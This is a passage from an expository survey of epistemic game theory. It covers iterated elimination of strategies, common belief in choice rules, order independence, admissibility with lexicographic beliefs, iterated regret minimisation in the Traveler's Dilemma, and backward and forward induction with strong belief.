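The converse is easier and doesn't need monotonicity. Let F be the set of strategy profiles that survive elimination, and consider a model with one state for each profile of the game. At every state in F, each player considers exactly the profiles in F possible. Elimination has stopped, so each surviving strategy is acceptable against the opponents' surviving strategies. So at every state in F, all players follow their rules, and since they all know the state is in F, this is common knowledge.

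For any choice rule, every profile that survives elimination is compatible with common knowledge that everyone follows the rule. If the rule is not monotonic, players with this common knowledge may also choose strategies that elimination removes.

This construction avoids the problem of choosing a belief for every survivor at once, which limits the expected-utility theorem in infinite games. All players in F consider the same profiles possible, and the rule itself checks whether some belief about them supports a strategy. But the model leaves out part of the players' reasoning. In Bernheim's cycle, for example, a player A who chooses a₁ considers all of B's surviving strategies possible, and the model doesn't record that A expects b₃. Zoble's counterexamples depend on these details, because they require types that assign probabilities to what the opponent expects. They are therefore consistent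 with Apt and Zvesper's theorem, which defines probabilistic beliefs only for finite games.

### Comparing strategies with all alternatives or only with survivors

In every round, T compares a strategy with all of the player's original strategies, including those it has already removed. Apt and Zvesper call this the global version of elimination. Most textbooks use a local version, which compares a strategy only with those that remain. The corresponding operator U keeps s if φ(s, A, B) holds, where A is the set of the player's remaining strategies.

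Tarski's theorem doesn't apply to U, because U can keep a strategy in a smaller collection that it removes from a larger one. In the full three-by-three game, U removes M because a mixture of T and B dominates it. But if only M remains for Row and only R for Column, U keeps M because Row has no alternative. The same happens with any rule that rejects some strategy in the full game but accepts every strategy that has no alternative.

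Apt and Zvesper get around this by comparing the local operator with a global one. Let T keep the best responses and let U remove the strategies that a remaining strategy strictly dominates. No strategy, remaining or not, can strictly dominate a best response, so T(G) ⊆ U(G) for every collection G. Suppose that after n rounds the collection Tⁿ lies inside Uⁿ. Then

Tⁿ⁺¹ = T(Tⁿ) ⊆ T(Uⁿ) ⊆ U(Uⁿ) = Uⁿ⁺¹.

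The first inclusion holds because T is monotonic, and the second because T removes at least as much as U. Players with common belief in rationality choose only strategies that survive T, so their strategies also survive U. For finite games, this result holds for dominance by mixed strategies and all three kinds of belief. For infinite games, Apt and Zvesper prove it for point beliefs and dominance by pure strategies.

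The result doesn't rule out that U leaves too many strategies. This can't happen with strict dominance in a finite game, but *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* describes infinite games in which it does. In the simplest one, a single player names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Larger numbers strictly dominate smaller ones, and there is no largest number, so global elimination removes them all. Local elimination can start by removing every number above ½. It can then remove every number below ½, because ½ dominates them, which leaves only ½. The same method can leave any other number between 0 and 1.

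A two-player game in the same paper shows a more subtle failure. Player 1 chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and so on, and player 2 chooses from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on. Either player can also choose 1. Each player receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both receive 0 if both choose 1.

At first, 0 is the only strictly dominated strategy. Once it is removed, 3/4 guarantees player 2 at least 2/3, so it dominates 1/2. Next 2/3 goes, then 3/4, and so on. After all the finite rounds, each player has only 1 left, and local elimination stops. But if both players choose 1, both get 0, and either would get more by choosing any positive number below 1. Global elimination still compares 1 with these numbers, so it removes 1 as well. Nothing survives, so no choices in this game are compatible with common knowledge that players avoid strictly dominated strategies.

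For dominance by pure strategies, the paper also proves that the local and global versions leave the same strategies if and only if every non-empty collection at which local elimination can stop is *bounded*. A collection is bounded if, whenever some strategy dominates a member, at least one undominated strategy dominates that member.

The reason is that local elimination never removes a strategy that dominates another and is itself undominated. Suppose b dominates a surviving strategy a. If b were still present, local elimination would not have stopped, so an earlier round must have removed b because some other strategy c dominated it. All the strategies the opponents have now were also available to them then, so c still dominates b. A dominated strategy can therefore survive only if every strategy that dominates it is dominated by another, and so on without end, as in the game of naming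 a number.

This problem doesn't arise in games with compact strategy sets if each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in their own strategy, meaning that it may jump up at a point but not down. It also doesn't arise in quasisupermodular games, which include many models where a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. In both kinds of games, one can safely use the local version, which is simpler to compute.

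### Trost's four properties

Apt and Zvesper's theorem needs only one condition, partly because elimination is global in their setup and a player's rule depends only on the set of strategies the opponents might choose. In *On the Equivalence between Iterated Application of Choice Rules and Common Belief* (2014; journal version 2019), Trost looked for conditions under which iterated application of a choice rule and common belief in following it give exactly the same profiles in a general class of games.

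Besides a technical assumption called regularity, four properties suffice:

- reflexivity
- monotonicity
- Aizerman's property
- independence of payoff equivalent conditions

Trost also shows that the theorem becomes false if any one of the four properties is dropped, though a rule that lacks one may still give the same answer under both approaches in particular games.

Trost's abstract names these properties but doesn't define them. Monotonicity and Aizerman's property have standard definitions, which may differ in detail from Trost's. Reflexivity and regularity have no single established meaning for choice rules.

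The standard version of Aizerman's property comes from choice theory, which studies how the options people choose depend on what is available. Qian (2016), in *Three Essays on Game Theory*, states it as follows. Let c(X) be the set of acceptable options when X is available. Then

c(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X implies c(Y) ⊆ c(X).

This means that if some of the rejected options disappear, the other rejected options stay rejected. Maximising a fixed utility has this property. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine violates it. Offered wines at 10, 20 and 30, the diner orders the one at 20 and rejects the other two. But if the restaurant runs out of the wine at 10, the diner orders the one at 30.

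This kind of stability matters because local elimination applies the rule only to the strategies that remain, while players can still choose any of their original strategies. If removing rejected strategies never changes which of the others a monotonic rule accepts, then local and global elimination agree in every round of a finite game. As the opponents' strategies are eliminated, monotonicity ensures that the rule, applied to all of a player's original strategies, never accepts one it rejected earlier. The strategies missing from the local comparison are therefore ones the rule would still reject, so leaving them out doesn't change which others it accepts.

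Aizerman's property in its textbook form is only half of this condition, because it allows accepted strategies to become unacceptable. Consider a player who accepts anything but the worst option, and whose three strategies pay 1, 2 and 3 whatever the opponents do. Under common belief that everyone follows this rule, the player can choose the strategy that pays 2 or the one that pays 3. Local elimination removes the strategy that pays 1, and then the one that pays 2, which is now the worst. This rule has Aizerman's property, so a theorem about local elimination needs another condition to exclude the rule.

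Independence of payoff equivalent conditions presumably means that a player's choice doesn't depend on distinctions between circumstances if each strategy gives the same payoff in all of them. Elimination distinguishes circumstances only by the opponents' strategies, whereas a player in a model of common belief may also distinguish between opponents who choose the same strategy but have different beliefs. These distinctions don't affect payoffs, but an unusual choice rule could still depend on them.

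Suppose, for instance, that players maximise expected utility if they consider at most two scenarios, but accept any strategy if they consider three or more. This rule is monotonic, because considering more scenarios never makes a strategy less acceptable. Let Row have one strategy that always yields utility 1 and another that always yields 0, and let Column have two strategies. Elimination involves only two scenarios, one for each of Column's strategies, so it removes Row's worse strategy. But if Row considers three types of Column possible, Row can follow the rule, believe that Column does too, and still choose the worse strategy. Apt and Zvesper exclude such cases, because their rules depend only on sets of strategies.

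Trost mentions two earlier results of the kind the theorem generalises. One is the equivalence for mixed strict dominance in finite games. The other is a 2003 result by Mariotti about players who choose best responses to point beliefs. It covers games with continuous payoffs and strategy sets that are compact and Hausdorff (any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods).

### Does the order of elimination matter?

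Each round of elimination may remove all the rejected strategies or only some of them. A procedure is order independent if this choice doesn't affect the final result. Elimination is not order independent for a diner who picks the second-cheapest of three wines priced at 10, 20 and 30. If we remove the wines at 10 and 30 together, the one at 20 remains. If we first remove only the wine at 10, the one at 20 becomes the cheapest, so the diner rejects it and the one at 30 remains.

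Chen, Long and Luo (2005) proved in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* that global elimination of strictly dominated strategies is always order independent, even with infinite strategy sets and discontinuous payoffs. *Iterated elimination procedures* (Luo, Qian and Qu, 2019) and Qian's thesis treat order independence for choice rules in general. In the thesis, a rule c assigns to every set X of strategy profiles the acceptable subset c(X), and each round may replace X with any set Y such that c(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X. Qian shows that such a procedure always ends if it can run for enough rounds. If Y ⊆ X always implies c(Y) ⊆ c(X), every order of elimination leads to the same final set. That set is the union of all the sets that c leaves unchanged, which is again the largest fixpoint from Tarski's theorem.

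Local strict dominance doesn't satisfy this condition, since any strategy becomes acceptable if we remove all its competitors. But in a finite game, elimination never removes all the competitors that dominate a strategy while the strategy itself remains. Luo and colleagues therefore require monotonicity only along possible elimination paths. Their condition, Monotonicity\*, is that c(Y) ⊆ c(X) whenever elimination can lead from the full game to X and from X to Y, so a rejected strategy never becomes acceptable later. Monotonicity\* is enough for order independence in any game.

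Qian shows that in finite games it is enough to check one round at a time. The condition is then the textbook version of Aizerman's property, applied only to sets that elimination can reach. In infinite games, a rejected option can become acceptable even though no single round makes it so. Qian's example is a rule for choosing from −1 and the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rule rejects −1 whenever a whole number is available, and rejects the smallest available whole number whenever there are at least two. If we remove −1 first and then the whole numbers one by one, nothing remains, but if we keep −1 until the whole numbers are gone, it becomes acceptable and remains.

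These conditions also cover rules that don't describe individual choice. In Attila Ambrus's coalitional rationalizability, groups of players can implicitly agree to avoid certain strategies if doing so benefits every member. Ambrus proved order independence only under a restriction on what each round may remove. Qian shows that the rule satisfies the one-round condition, so the restriction is unnecessary.

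According to Trost (2012), in *An Epistemic Rationale for Order-Independence*, under fairly general conditions an elimination procedure is order independent exactly when common belief in following the rule characterises its solution. The most demanding condition is the "independence of irrelevant acts", which the journal version renames the independence of unfavorable acts. In decision theory, an act is an option described by the outcome it produces in each possible circumstance, so a strategy is an act whose outcome depends on the opponents' choices. Trost finds that the equivalence fails under two weaker versions of the condition, although some connections between order independence and common belief remain.

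Trost's result gives a reason beyond convenience to care about order independence, but, as Qian notes, it concerns finite games. Order independence alone doesn't show that a procedure gives the right answer. In the infinite game where each player receives the smaller of the two numbers, local elimination is order independent because it can remove only one strategy at a time. It ends with both players choosing 1, which neither would do if they avoided strictly dominated strategies.

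### Sets of strategies as responses to sets

So far, each rule has accepted or rejected strategies one at a time. Duggan and Le Breton (2014), in *Choice-theoretic Solutions for Strategic Form Games*, represent a player's decision as a set of plausible strategies. For finite games, they define a choice structure, which specifies the sets that are viable for each player given the sets of strategies that the others might choose. A viable set can't contain another viable set, and none of its members may be strictly dominated against the others' sets. A *solution* assigns each player a set that is viable given everyone else's, like an equilibrium with sets in place of individual strategies.

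In the coordination game with options 1 and 2, suppose that each player's viable set consists of all best responses to beliefs about the other's viable set. This condition has three solutions: both players have the set {1}, both have {2}, or both have {1, 2}. The largest solution contains every option that survives elimination, and the two smaller ones correspond to the pure equilibria.

Duggan and Le Breton focus on three properties of choice structures. To state them, let Y and Z each be a collection of strategy sets, one for each player.

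- A choice structure is *monotonic* if shrinking the others' sets always leaves a player with a viable set inside any set that was viable before.
- It is *hard* if any strategies that belong to a viable set against Y or against Z also belong to every viable set against the union of Y and Z.
- It is *closed* if overlaps also contain viable sets. In particular, if two solutions overlap, each player must have a viable set inside the overlap when the others' strategies come from the overlap too.

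If every player always has exactly one viable set, the monotonic and hard structures are the same. In both, a player's viable set never loses a member when the others' sets grow, which is Apt and Zvesper's condition. The structures can differ when a player has several viable sets, for example because the player needs only one of two equally good strategies.

Hardness leads to a largest solution. If Y and Z are both solutions, every strategy in either one remains viable against their union, so the union is self-justifying and Tarski's argument applies. Duggan and Le Breton give conditions under which there is a unique largest solution that elimination reaches regardless of order. They show that this solution contains the profiles players can choose if the choice structure is common knowledge.

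Smallest solutions give sharper predictions, but a game may have several, as the coordination game does. Duggan and Le Breton prove that, under suitable conditions, games they call equilibrium safe have only one. These games include all two-player zero-sum games and all games with a single mixed-strategy equilibrium.

One of Duggan and Le Breton's applications is a rule for players who know how the others rank the outcomes but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Tilman Börgers had shown in 1993 that a strategy is a best response for *some* utility function with the given ranking unless, for every set of strategies the opponents might be limited to, some pure strategy weakly dominates it on that set. Duggan and Le Breton show that iterated elimination of strategies dominated in this sense leaves exactly the profiles compatible with common knowledge of the rankings and of rationality.

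In the three-by-three game, expected-utility maximisers eliminate M first, but under this rule M survives. Against L and C, T gives 3 and 0, B gives 0 and 3, and M always gives 1, so neither T nor B weakly dominates M on that set. If Row is very cautious and values 3 only slightly more than 1, M is the best choice when L and C are equally likely. All the other strategies survive too, so we lose the prediction that play will be (T, L), which depended on knowing the sizes of the payoffs.

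### Hierarchies of choice functions

To state common belief in a choice rule, we need a model of what players believe about each other's rules and beliefs. Harsanyi's types describe players by probabilities, but not every rule uses them. *Choice Structures in Games*, by Galeazzi and Marti, illustrates this with a game between Ida, who chooses u, m, c or d, and Joe, who chooses l or r:

| Ida's choice | Ida's payoff if Joe chooses l | Ida's payoff if Joe chooses r | Joe's payoff from l | Joe's payoff from r |
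|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **m** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **d** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If both players maximise expected utility, suitable mixtures of u and c dominate m and d. Joe then has no reason to choose r, and only (u, l) survives.

Suppose instead that players may hold a *set* of probability distributions, and choose the strategy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. If Ida has no idea what Joe will do, c and d are both best, because each guarantees at least 1 while u and m might yield 0. So Ida may choose d, and Joe may choose r because he expects d. Now u, c and d survive for Ida, and l and r for Joe, which is a different answer from before. Larry Epstein showed in 1997 that iterated elimination and rationalizability also agree under this rule, if dominance is suitably redefined.

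Epstein's players have preferences that rank the available acts. *Choice Structures in Games* also allows choice rules that don't correspond to any ranking. Suppose Ida believes that the probability of r is between 0.25 and 1, and minimises her largest expected regret. With all four strategies available, her largest expected regret is 3 for u, m and c and 3.25 for d, so she accepts u, m and c. If u becomes unavailable, the best payoff she could have got against l falls from 5 to 3. Her largest expected regret is now 3 for m, 1.5 for c and 1.75 for d, so she accepts only c. No fixed ranking of the strategies can explain this, because m would still be among the best after u was removed.

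Galeazzi and Marti therefore describe a player by a choice function, which specifies the acceptable acts in every finite menu. Ida's first-order attitudes are her choices between acts whose outcomes depend on what Joe does. Her second-order attitudes are her choices between acts whose outcomes depend on both Joe's action and his first-order attitudes. One such act might pay Ida only if Joe chooses l and is a regret minimiser. Her third-order attitudes involve Joe's second-order attitudes, and so on.

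Ida's attitudes must be coherent across levels. An act that depends only on Joe's action can also appear in a second-order menu, where Joe's attitudes don't affect its outcome. Ida must choose between such acts in the same way at both levels. An infinite sequence of attitudes that is coherent at every level is called a choice hierarchy, and it plays the same role as a belief hierarchy for probabilities.

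Galeazzi and Marti prove that one *universal choice structure* contains all coherent choice hierarchies. Any other choice structure maps into it in exactly one way that preserves the players' attitudes. The universal choice structure is complete, meaning that every choice function over acts that depend on the opponent's action and hierarchy belongs to some type. It contains an embedded copy of the universal structure for preferences, which contains the universal structure for probabilities. The construction needs no topological assumptions.

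In these models, players can be uncertain about each other's choice rules as well as each other's beliefs. In one of Galeazzi and Marti's examples, Ida minimises regret, while Joe either maximises expected utility or guards against the worst case, depending on his type. The theorem guarantees that such models exist but doesn't determine what the players will choose. Whether common belief in their rules leads to the same strategies as elimination depends on properties of the rules, such as monotonicity.

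## Rules for which plain common belief is not enough

When a choice rule is not monotonic, common belief that everyone follows it can permit strategies that elimination removes. Justifying the elimination then requires a different assumption about beliefs.

### Weak dominance

Apt and Zvesper show the problem with a small game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

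D weakly dominates U because it ties with U against L and does better against R. R weakly dominates L because it ties with L against U and does better against D. Elimination therefore removes U and L in the first round and leaves (D, R).

But suppose Row plays U, Column plays L, and each knows the other's choice. Row considers only L possible, and against L alone, U is as good as D. Column considers only U possible, and against U alone, L is as good as R. Both players avoid weakly dominated strategies, and this is common knowledge. The same argument works for any pure Nash equilibrium that elimination removes, since each player's strategy is acceptable to someone who is certain of the others' strategies.

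Row has a reason to reject U only if R might happen. A strategy in a finite game is *admissible*, meaning that no pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates it, if and only if it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability to everything the opponents could do. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, therefore assume that players start with such beliefs. But a player who believes that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies has to give those strategies probability zero.

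Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, examined this conflict in a model where each player's choice set contains *every* strategy that is admissible given what the opponent might choose. This excludes (U, L) in the game above, because D and R always belong to the choice sets and neither player can be sure that the other won't use them. But Samuelson proved that in some games common knowledge of admissibility is contradictory. We can get an example by changing only Column's payoffs:

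| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Column might choose R, Row will choose only D. But then Column will choose only L, which contradicts the assumption that Column might choose R. If Column will not choose R, Row has no reason to reject U. But if Row might choose U, R could be a good response, so Column might choose it after all. Elimination still gives an answer, (D, L). It removes U because Column might choose R, and then removes R because Row will choose D, even though removing R takes away the reason for removing U.

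Samuelson also showed that common knowledge of admissibility may not determine which strategies to reject. Suppose Column gets 0 from (U, R) and 1 from every other outcome. Row should reject U if Column might play R, and Column should reject R if Row might play U. So either Row rejects U and Column keeps both strategies, or Column rejects R and Row keeps both. Elimination removes U and R together, even though the only reason to reject either one is that the other might be played.

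### Infinitely unlikely strategies

*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) resolves the conflict by letting a player treat a strategy as possible but infinitely unlikely. Each player has a lexicographic belief, which is a finite sequence of probability distributions. The player compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the first distribution and uses each later one only to break remaining ties. A belief has full support if its distributions together cover every possibility.

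In the second game, Row's primary belief can be that Column chooses L, and Row's secondary belief can be that Column chooses R. U and D tie under the primary belief, and D is better under the secondary one, so Row chooses D. Row expects Column to be rational and still has a reason to reject U.

In this approach, a player is rational if their belief has full support and their strategy is optimal under it. A player *assumes* an event if they consider it infinitely more likely than its complement. Rationality and common assumption of rationality means that every player is rational, assumes the others are rational, assumes the others are rational and assume the same of their opponents, and so on.

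This condition still doesn't always lead to the result of elimination. In a game from *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012), Bob can stay out and get 2, or go in. If he goes in, he chooses Left or Right while Ann chooses Up or Down. Bob's payoff is listed first. We can set Ann's payoff to 0 when Bob stays out, because her choice then makes no difference.

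| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **In-Left** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **In-Right** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Out strictly dominates In-Left. Once In-Left is gone, Down weakly dominates Up, and once Up is gone, Bob prefers In-Right. Elimination leaves (In-Right, Down).

One type structure has a single type for each player. Bob expects Up, so only Out is rational for him. Ann considers Out most likely, In-Left infinitely less likely, and In-Right infinitely less likely again. She assumes that Bob is rational, because she considers Out infinitely more likely than either of his irrational choices, and she can rank those two in any order. Her best response is Up. Rationality and common assumption of rationality therefore hold at (Out, Up), which elimination removes.

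The result changes if we add a type of Bob who expects Down. In-Right is rational for this type, but In-Left is not rational for any type. To assume that Bob is rational, Ann must now consider In-Right infinitely more likely than In-Left, so she chooses Down.

Brandenburger and colleagues therefore use *complete* type structures, which contain every possible full-support belief and at least one belief without full support. The latter is included because a player who considers everything possible should also consider it possible that the opponent does not. In a complete structure, rationality and m levels of assumption of rationality lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of elimination. Elimination in a finite game ends after finitely many rounds, so a finite number of levels of assumption is always enough to justify its final result.

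But Brandenburger and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the levels cannot all hold together in a complete structure. Roughly, Ann would have to consider types of Bob that satisfy two levels infinitely more likely than those that satisfy only one, types that satisfy three infinitely more likely than those that satisfy only two, and so on. This requires infinitely many grades of likelihood, but a lexicographic belief has only finitely many.

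Without completeness, rationality and common assumption of rationality can hold in every game, but the strategies this condition permits depend on the type structure. These strategies always form what Brandenburger and colleagues call a self-admissible set. Each player's strategies in such a set are admissible both in the whole game and against the other player's part of the set. If a strategy in the set gives its player the same payoffs as a mixture, the set also contains every strategy in the mixture. The outside-option game has three self-admissible sets: Out with Up, Out with both Up and Down, and In-Right with Down. Only the last is the result of elimination.

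Later work avoids the impossibility by weakening the notion of assumption. Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, describe weak assumption, which Catonini introduced in 2013 and Yang in 2015. It requires only the payoff-relevant parts of an event to be infinitely more likely than the event's complement, so differences that concern only the opponent's beliefs no longer need separate levels of likelihood. Catonini and De Vito's own notion, cautious belief, works the same way. It closely follows the logic of lexicographic rationalizability, a procedure that Dale Stahl proposed in 1995 and that gives the same result as iterated admissibility.

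### When rationality is all that players know

In Apt and Zvesper's game, Row can justify U only by being certain of L, and nothing about Column's rationality supports that certainty. Halpern and Pass (2009), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, exclude such certainty by requiring that *all* a player knows is that the others satisfy the appropriate rationality assumptions. The player must then consider every strategy compatible with those assumptions possible. This "all I know" operator lets them characterise iterated admissibility using ordinary probabilities and without complete type structures.

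Their first characterisation does not address one of Samuelson's worries. In the game where elimination leaves (D, L), Row rejects U at the first level because Column might choose R. At a higher level, Row knows that Column will choose L, so the original reason for rejecting U no longer applies. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, give a second characterisation that deals with this problem. They also show how to keep ordinary probabilities by replacing belief and "all I know" with approximate versions.

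### Iterated regret minimisation

Minimising regret is another rule that isn't monotonic. Halpern and Pass apply it repeatedly in *Iterated Regret Minimization*. Each round keeps the strategies with the smallest maximum regret, and the next round recalculates regret using only the remaining strategies, both the other players' and the player's own.

Their main example is the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each traveller asks for a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If they ask for the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the one who asked for less receives that amount plus a reward p, and the other receives the lower amount minus p. Suppose p is 2.

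For expected-utility maximisers, 100 is never a best response. If a traveller thinks the other might ask for 100, asking for 99 is better than asking for 100. Otherwise, it is better to ask for the highest amount the other might ask for. Once we eliminate 100, the same argument eliminates 99, and so on until only 2 is left. Players who are rational and hold common belief in rationality therefore both ask for 2. This holds for any p greater than 1.

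If the other traveller asks for m and you ask for more, you get m − 2, when you could have got m + 1 by asking for one dollar less than m. Your regret is therefore at most 3. If you ask for less than the other traveller, your regret grows with the gap between your requests. Asking for 95 when the other asks for 100 gives you 97, when asking for 99 would have given you 101, so your regret is 4. The maximum regret is higher still for lower requests, and reaches 97 for a request of 2. The first round therefore keeps the amounts from 96 to 100, which all have a maximum regret of 3.

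In the second round, both travellers choose from these five amounts, and the regrets are:

| Your request | Other asks 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **96** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **97** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **98** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **99** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **100** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only 97 has a maximum regret of 2, so both travellers ask for 97.

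People's choices are much closer to this than to 2. *Iterated Regret Minimization* cites an experiment in which Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for the game with p = 2. Of the 45 who submitted a single amount, 33 chose 95 or more and only 3 chose 2. Against all the submitted strategies, 97 did best, with an average of $85.09, and 2 did worst, with $3.92. Capra and colleagues (1999) found that people asked for high amounts when p was low. When p was high, they started much lower and moved towards 2 over repeated play. Iterated regret minimisation predicts this trend, because it selects 101 − 2p for p up to 49 and 2 for higher p.

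These results don't show that people minimise regret. Someone who maximises expected utility and correctly expects most others to ask for at least 95 would also ask for a high amount. Iterated regret minimisation can also lead to implausible choices. Halpern and Pass describe a coordination game in which it selects an equilibrium worth 2 to each player, although another is worth more than a million.

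Common belief that both travellers minimise regret does not lead to 97. If each is certain that the other will ask for 2, asking for 2 leaves no regret, so (2, 2) is compatible with common knowledge of the rule. Being certain that the other will ask for 97, the procedure's answer, does not justify asking for 97 either, because the best response to 97 is 96. The second round selects 97 only because it no longer counts 95 as an alternative. If 95 still counted, asking for 97 when the other asks for 96 would have a regret of 3, and all five amounts would remain.

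Making eliminated strategies infinitely unlikely would still leave the travellers expecting 97, so it doesn't help here. *Iterated Regret Minimization* reverses the order of the beliefs. In the primary belief, a player assumes nothing about the others. The secondary belief, which is infinitely less likely, is that the others minimise regret under *their* primary beliefs. The third is that they also use their secondary beliefs, and so on. The player first minimises regret under the primary belief, then uses each later belief to choose among the remaining strategies.

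In the Traveler's Dilemma, a traveller's primary belief is that the other may request any amount, and the requests that minimise regret are then 96 to 100. The secondary belief is that the other traveller requests one of these amounts, which narrows the choice to 97. Halpern and Pass prove that these graded beliefs lead to iterated regret minimisation in every finite game. Unlike common belief, graded beliefs do not require a player to be confident that the others follow the rule. They resemble models in which fewer people take each further step of reasoning about others.

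### Surprising moves and backward induction

In a game with several moves, players may see something they had given probability zero, and then they have to give up some of their beliefs. Common belief in rationality at the start of the game doesn't determine which ones.

One well-known example is the centipede game, in which players take turns to stop or continue. Pacuit and Roy's lecture slides use a three-move version. Ann can stop, which gives her 2 and Bob 1, or continue. Bob can then stop, which gives Ann 1 and Bob 6, or continue. If both continue, Ann can stop, which gives her 7 and Bob 5, or continue, which gives them 6 each.

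Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. Ann would stop at her last move, because 7 is more than 6. Bob would therefore stop at his, because 6 is more than 5. So Ann stops immediately, although both players would get more if they reached the end. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move one at a time, observe all earlier moves and have no ties between payoffs. His definition of rationality covers what players would do at every decision point, including points the game never reaches.

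Critics such as Robert Stalnaker asked what Bob should think if he has to move. Pacuit and Roy explain that either Ann made a mistake or she doesn't believe both that Bob is rational and that he expects her to stop at her last move. Either way, rationality is no longer common knowledge at the point where the argument relies on it. Bob's doubts can change the outcome in other games, but they have little effect in this centipede, because stopping is at least as good for him whatever Ann would do next.

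In *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, Catonini (2017) gives an example in which Ann can offer a bribe to Bob, a public officer. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and Bob reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, she can either carry out her plan, which gives each of them 1, or repent and go to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and Bob −3.

Ann and Bob can both be rational and start with common belief in rationality, yet not reach the backward-induction outcome, in which Ann offers the bribe, Bob accepts and Ann carries out her plan. Suppose Ann does nothing because she is certain that Bob would report a bribe, and Bob expects her to do nothing. If she offered a bribe anyway, Bob might conclude that she was irrational, expect her to repent, and report her. Ann can therefore believe that Bob is rational and still do nothing.

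### Strong belief and forward induction

In 2002 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi proposed a condition that restricts how players respond to surprises. Each player has a belief for every point in the game at which they might have to move, and updates by conditional probability whenever it applies. A player *strongly believes* an event if they give it probability 1 at every such point that could be reached if the event were true. Common strong belief in rationality means that each player strongly believes that the others are rational, strongly believes that the others are rational and strongly believe in their opponents' rationality, and so on.

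In the bribery game, a rational Ann might offer a bribe if she expects Bob to accept it, so an offer doesn't prove she is irrational. If Bob strongly believes she is rational, he must expect her to carry out her plan, so he accepts. If Ann believes Bob reasons this way, she offers the bribe. According to Catonini, when players' beliefs are unrestricted, this kind of reasoning gives the same outcome as backward induction in any game without relevant ties where players move one at a time.

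The condition also applies when players choose without seeing each other's moves. In the outside-option game, suppose Ann learns whether Bob has gone in, but not whether he has chosen Left or Right. In-Left is never rational for Bob, because staying out gives him more. In-Right is rational if he expects Ann to choose Down. So if Bob goes in and Ann strongly believes he is rational, she infers that he has chosen Right, and chooses Down. Bob expects this and goes in. Drawing conclusions about a player's plans from their earlier moves is called forward induction.

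Elimination of weakly dominated strategies gave the same result, (In-Right, Down). More generally, Bicchieri and Schulte show that common reasoning about admissibility gives exactly the backward-induction solution in most finite games where players observe all earlier moves, and typical forward-induction solutions in games where they don't.

### Why the available types matter

Battigalli and Friedenberg point out that strong belief is not monotonic. Someone who believes in the ordinary sense that Bob will choose Out also believes that he will choose Out or In-Right. Now suppose Ann is initially certain that Bob will stay out, but would expect In-Left if he went in. She strongly believes that Bob chooses Out, because she believes it at the start and it is impossible once he has gone in, so her belief at that point doesn't matter. But she does *not* strongly believe that he chooses Out or In-Right,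 because this event is still possible after he goes in and she no longer believes it.

A context that limits what Bob can believe can therefore change what Ann may do. Battigalli and Friedenberg imagine a society with a "lady's choice" convention, in which everyone thinks that Ann would choose Up in the hope of getting 3, and it is clear to everyone that everyone thinks this. No type of Bob expects Down, so his only rational choice is to stay out. If he went in, Ann could not explain his move as rational, so she could expect In-Left and choose Up. Bob stays out even though the players satisfy common strong belief in rationality.

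If the type structure also contains types of Bob who expect Down, going in no longer shows that he is irrational. Ann then has to expect In-Right, so Up is no longer a rational choice for her. Adding types of Bob can therefore rule out a choice by Ann. In a structure with fewer types, common strong belief can permit a strategy that elimination rules out, whereas ordinary common belief in expected-utility maximisation never does so in any type structure.

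Battigalli and Friedenberg characterise what common strong belief permits across all type structures. They call the possible results extensive-form best response sets, each of which contains a set of strategies for each player. Each strategy in a player's set is optimal under some system of beliefs in which that player strongly believes that the other player's strategy comes from the other player's set. The player's set must also include every other strategy that is optimal under that system. The outside-option game has three extensive-form best response sets: Out with Up, Out with both Up and Down, and In-Right with Down. These are also its self-admissible sets, which fits Brandenburger and colleagues' description of assumption and strong belief as closely related.

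In some games, the context does not affect the outcome. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that the first player always stops immediately in the centipede game they study, however many moves it has, and that both players always defect in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. More generally, if players move one at a time and observe all earlier moves, and there are no relevant payoff ties, common strong belief in rationality leads to the outcome of some pure Nash equilibrium, which need not be the backward-induction outcome. In the bribery game, for instance, there is also an equilibrium in which Ann does nothing because Bob would report her.

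Catonini argues that what Bob should believe after an unexpected bribe depends on why Ann was expected to do nothing. If a strong social convention makes everyone believe that officers report bribes, Bob may keep believing in the convention and conclude that Ann is irrational. He can then report her, which gives her a reason not to offer the bribe. But if Bob merely announced that he would report her, he may conclude that she didn't take him seriously. He can then still believe that she is rational, so he accepts the bribe, and Ann should not have believed his announcement. Catonini's selective rationalizability describes players who, like Bob in the second case, give up their beliefs about conventions or agreements before their beliefs in rationality.

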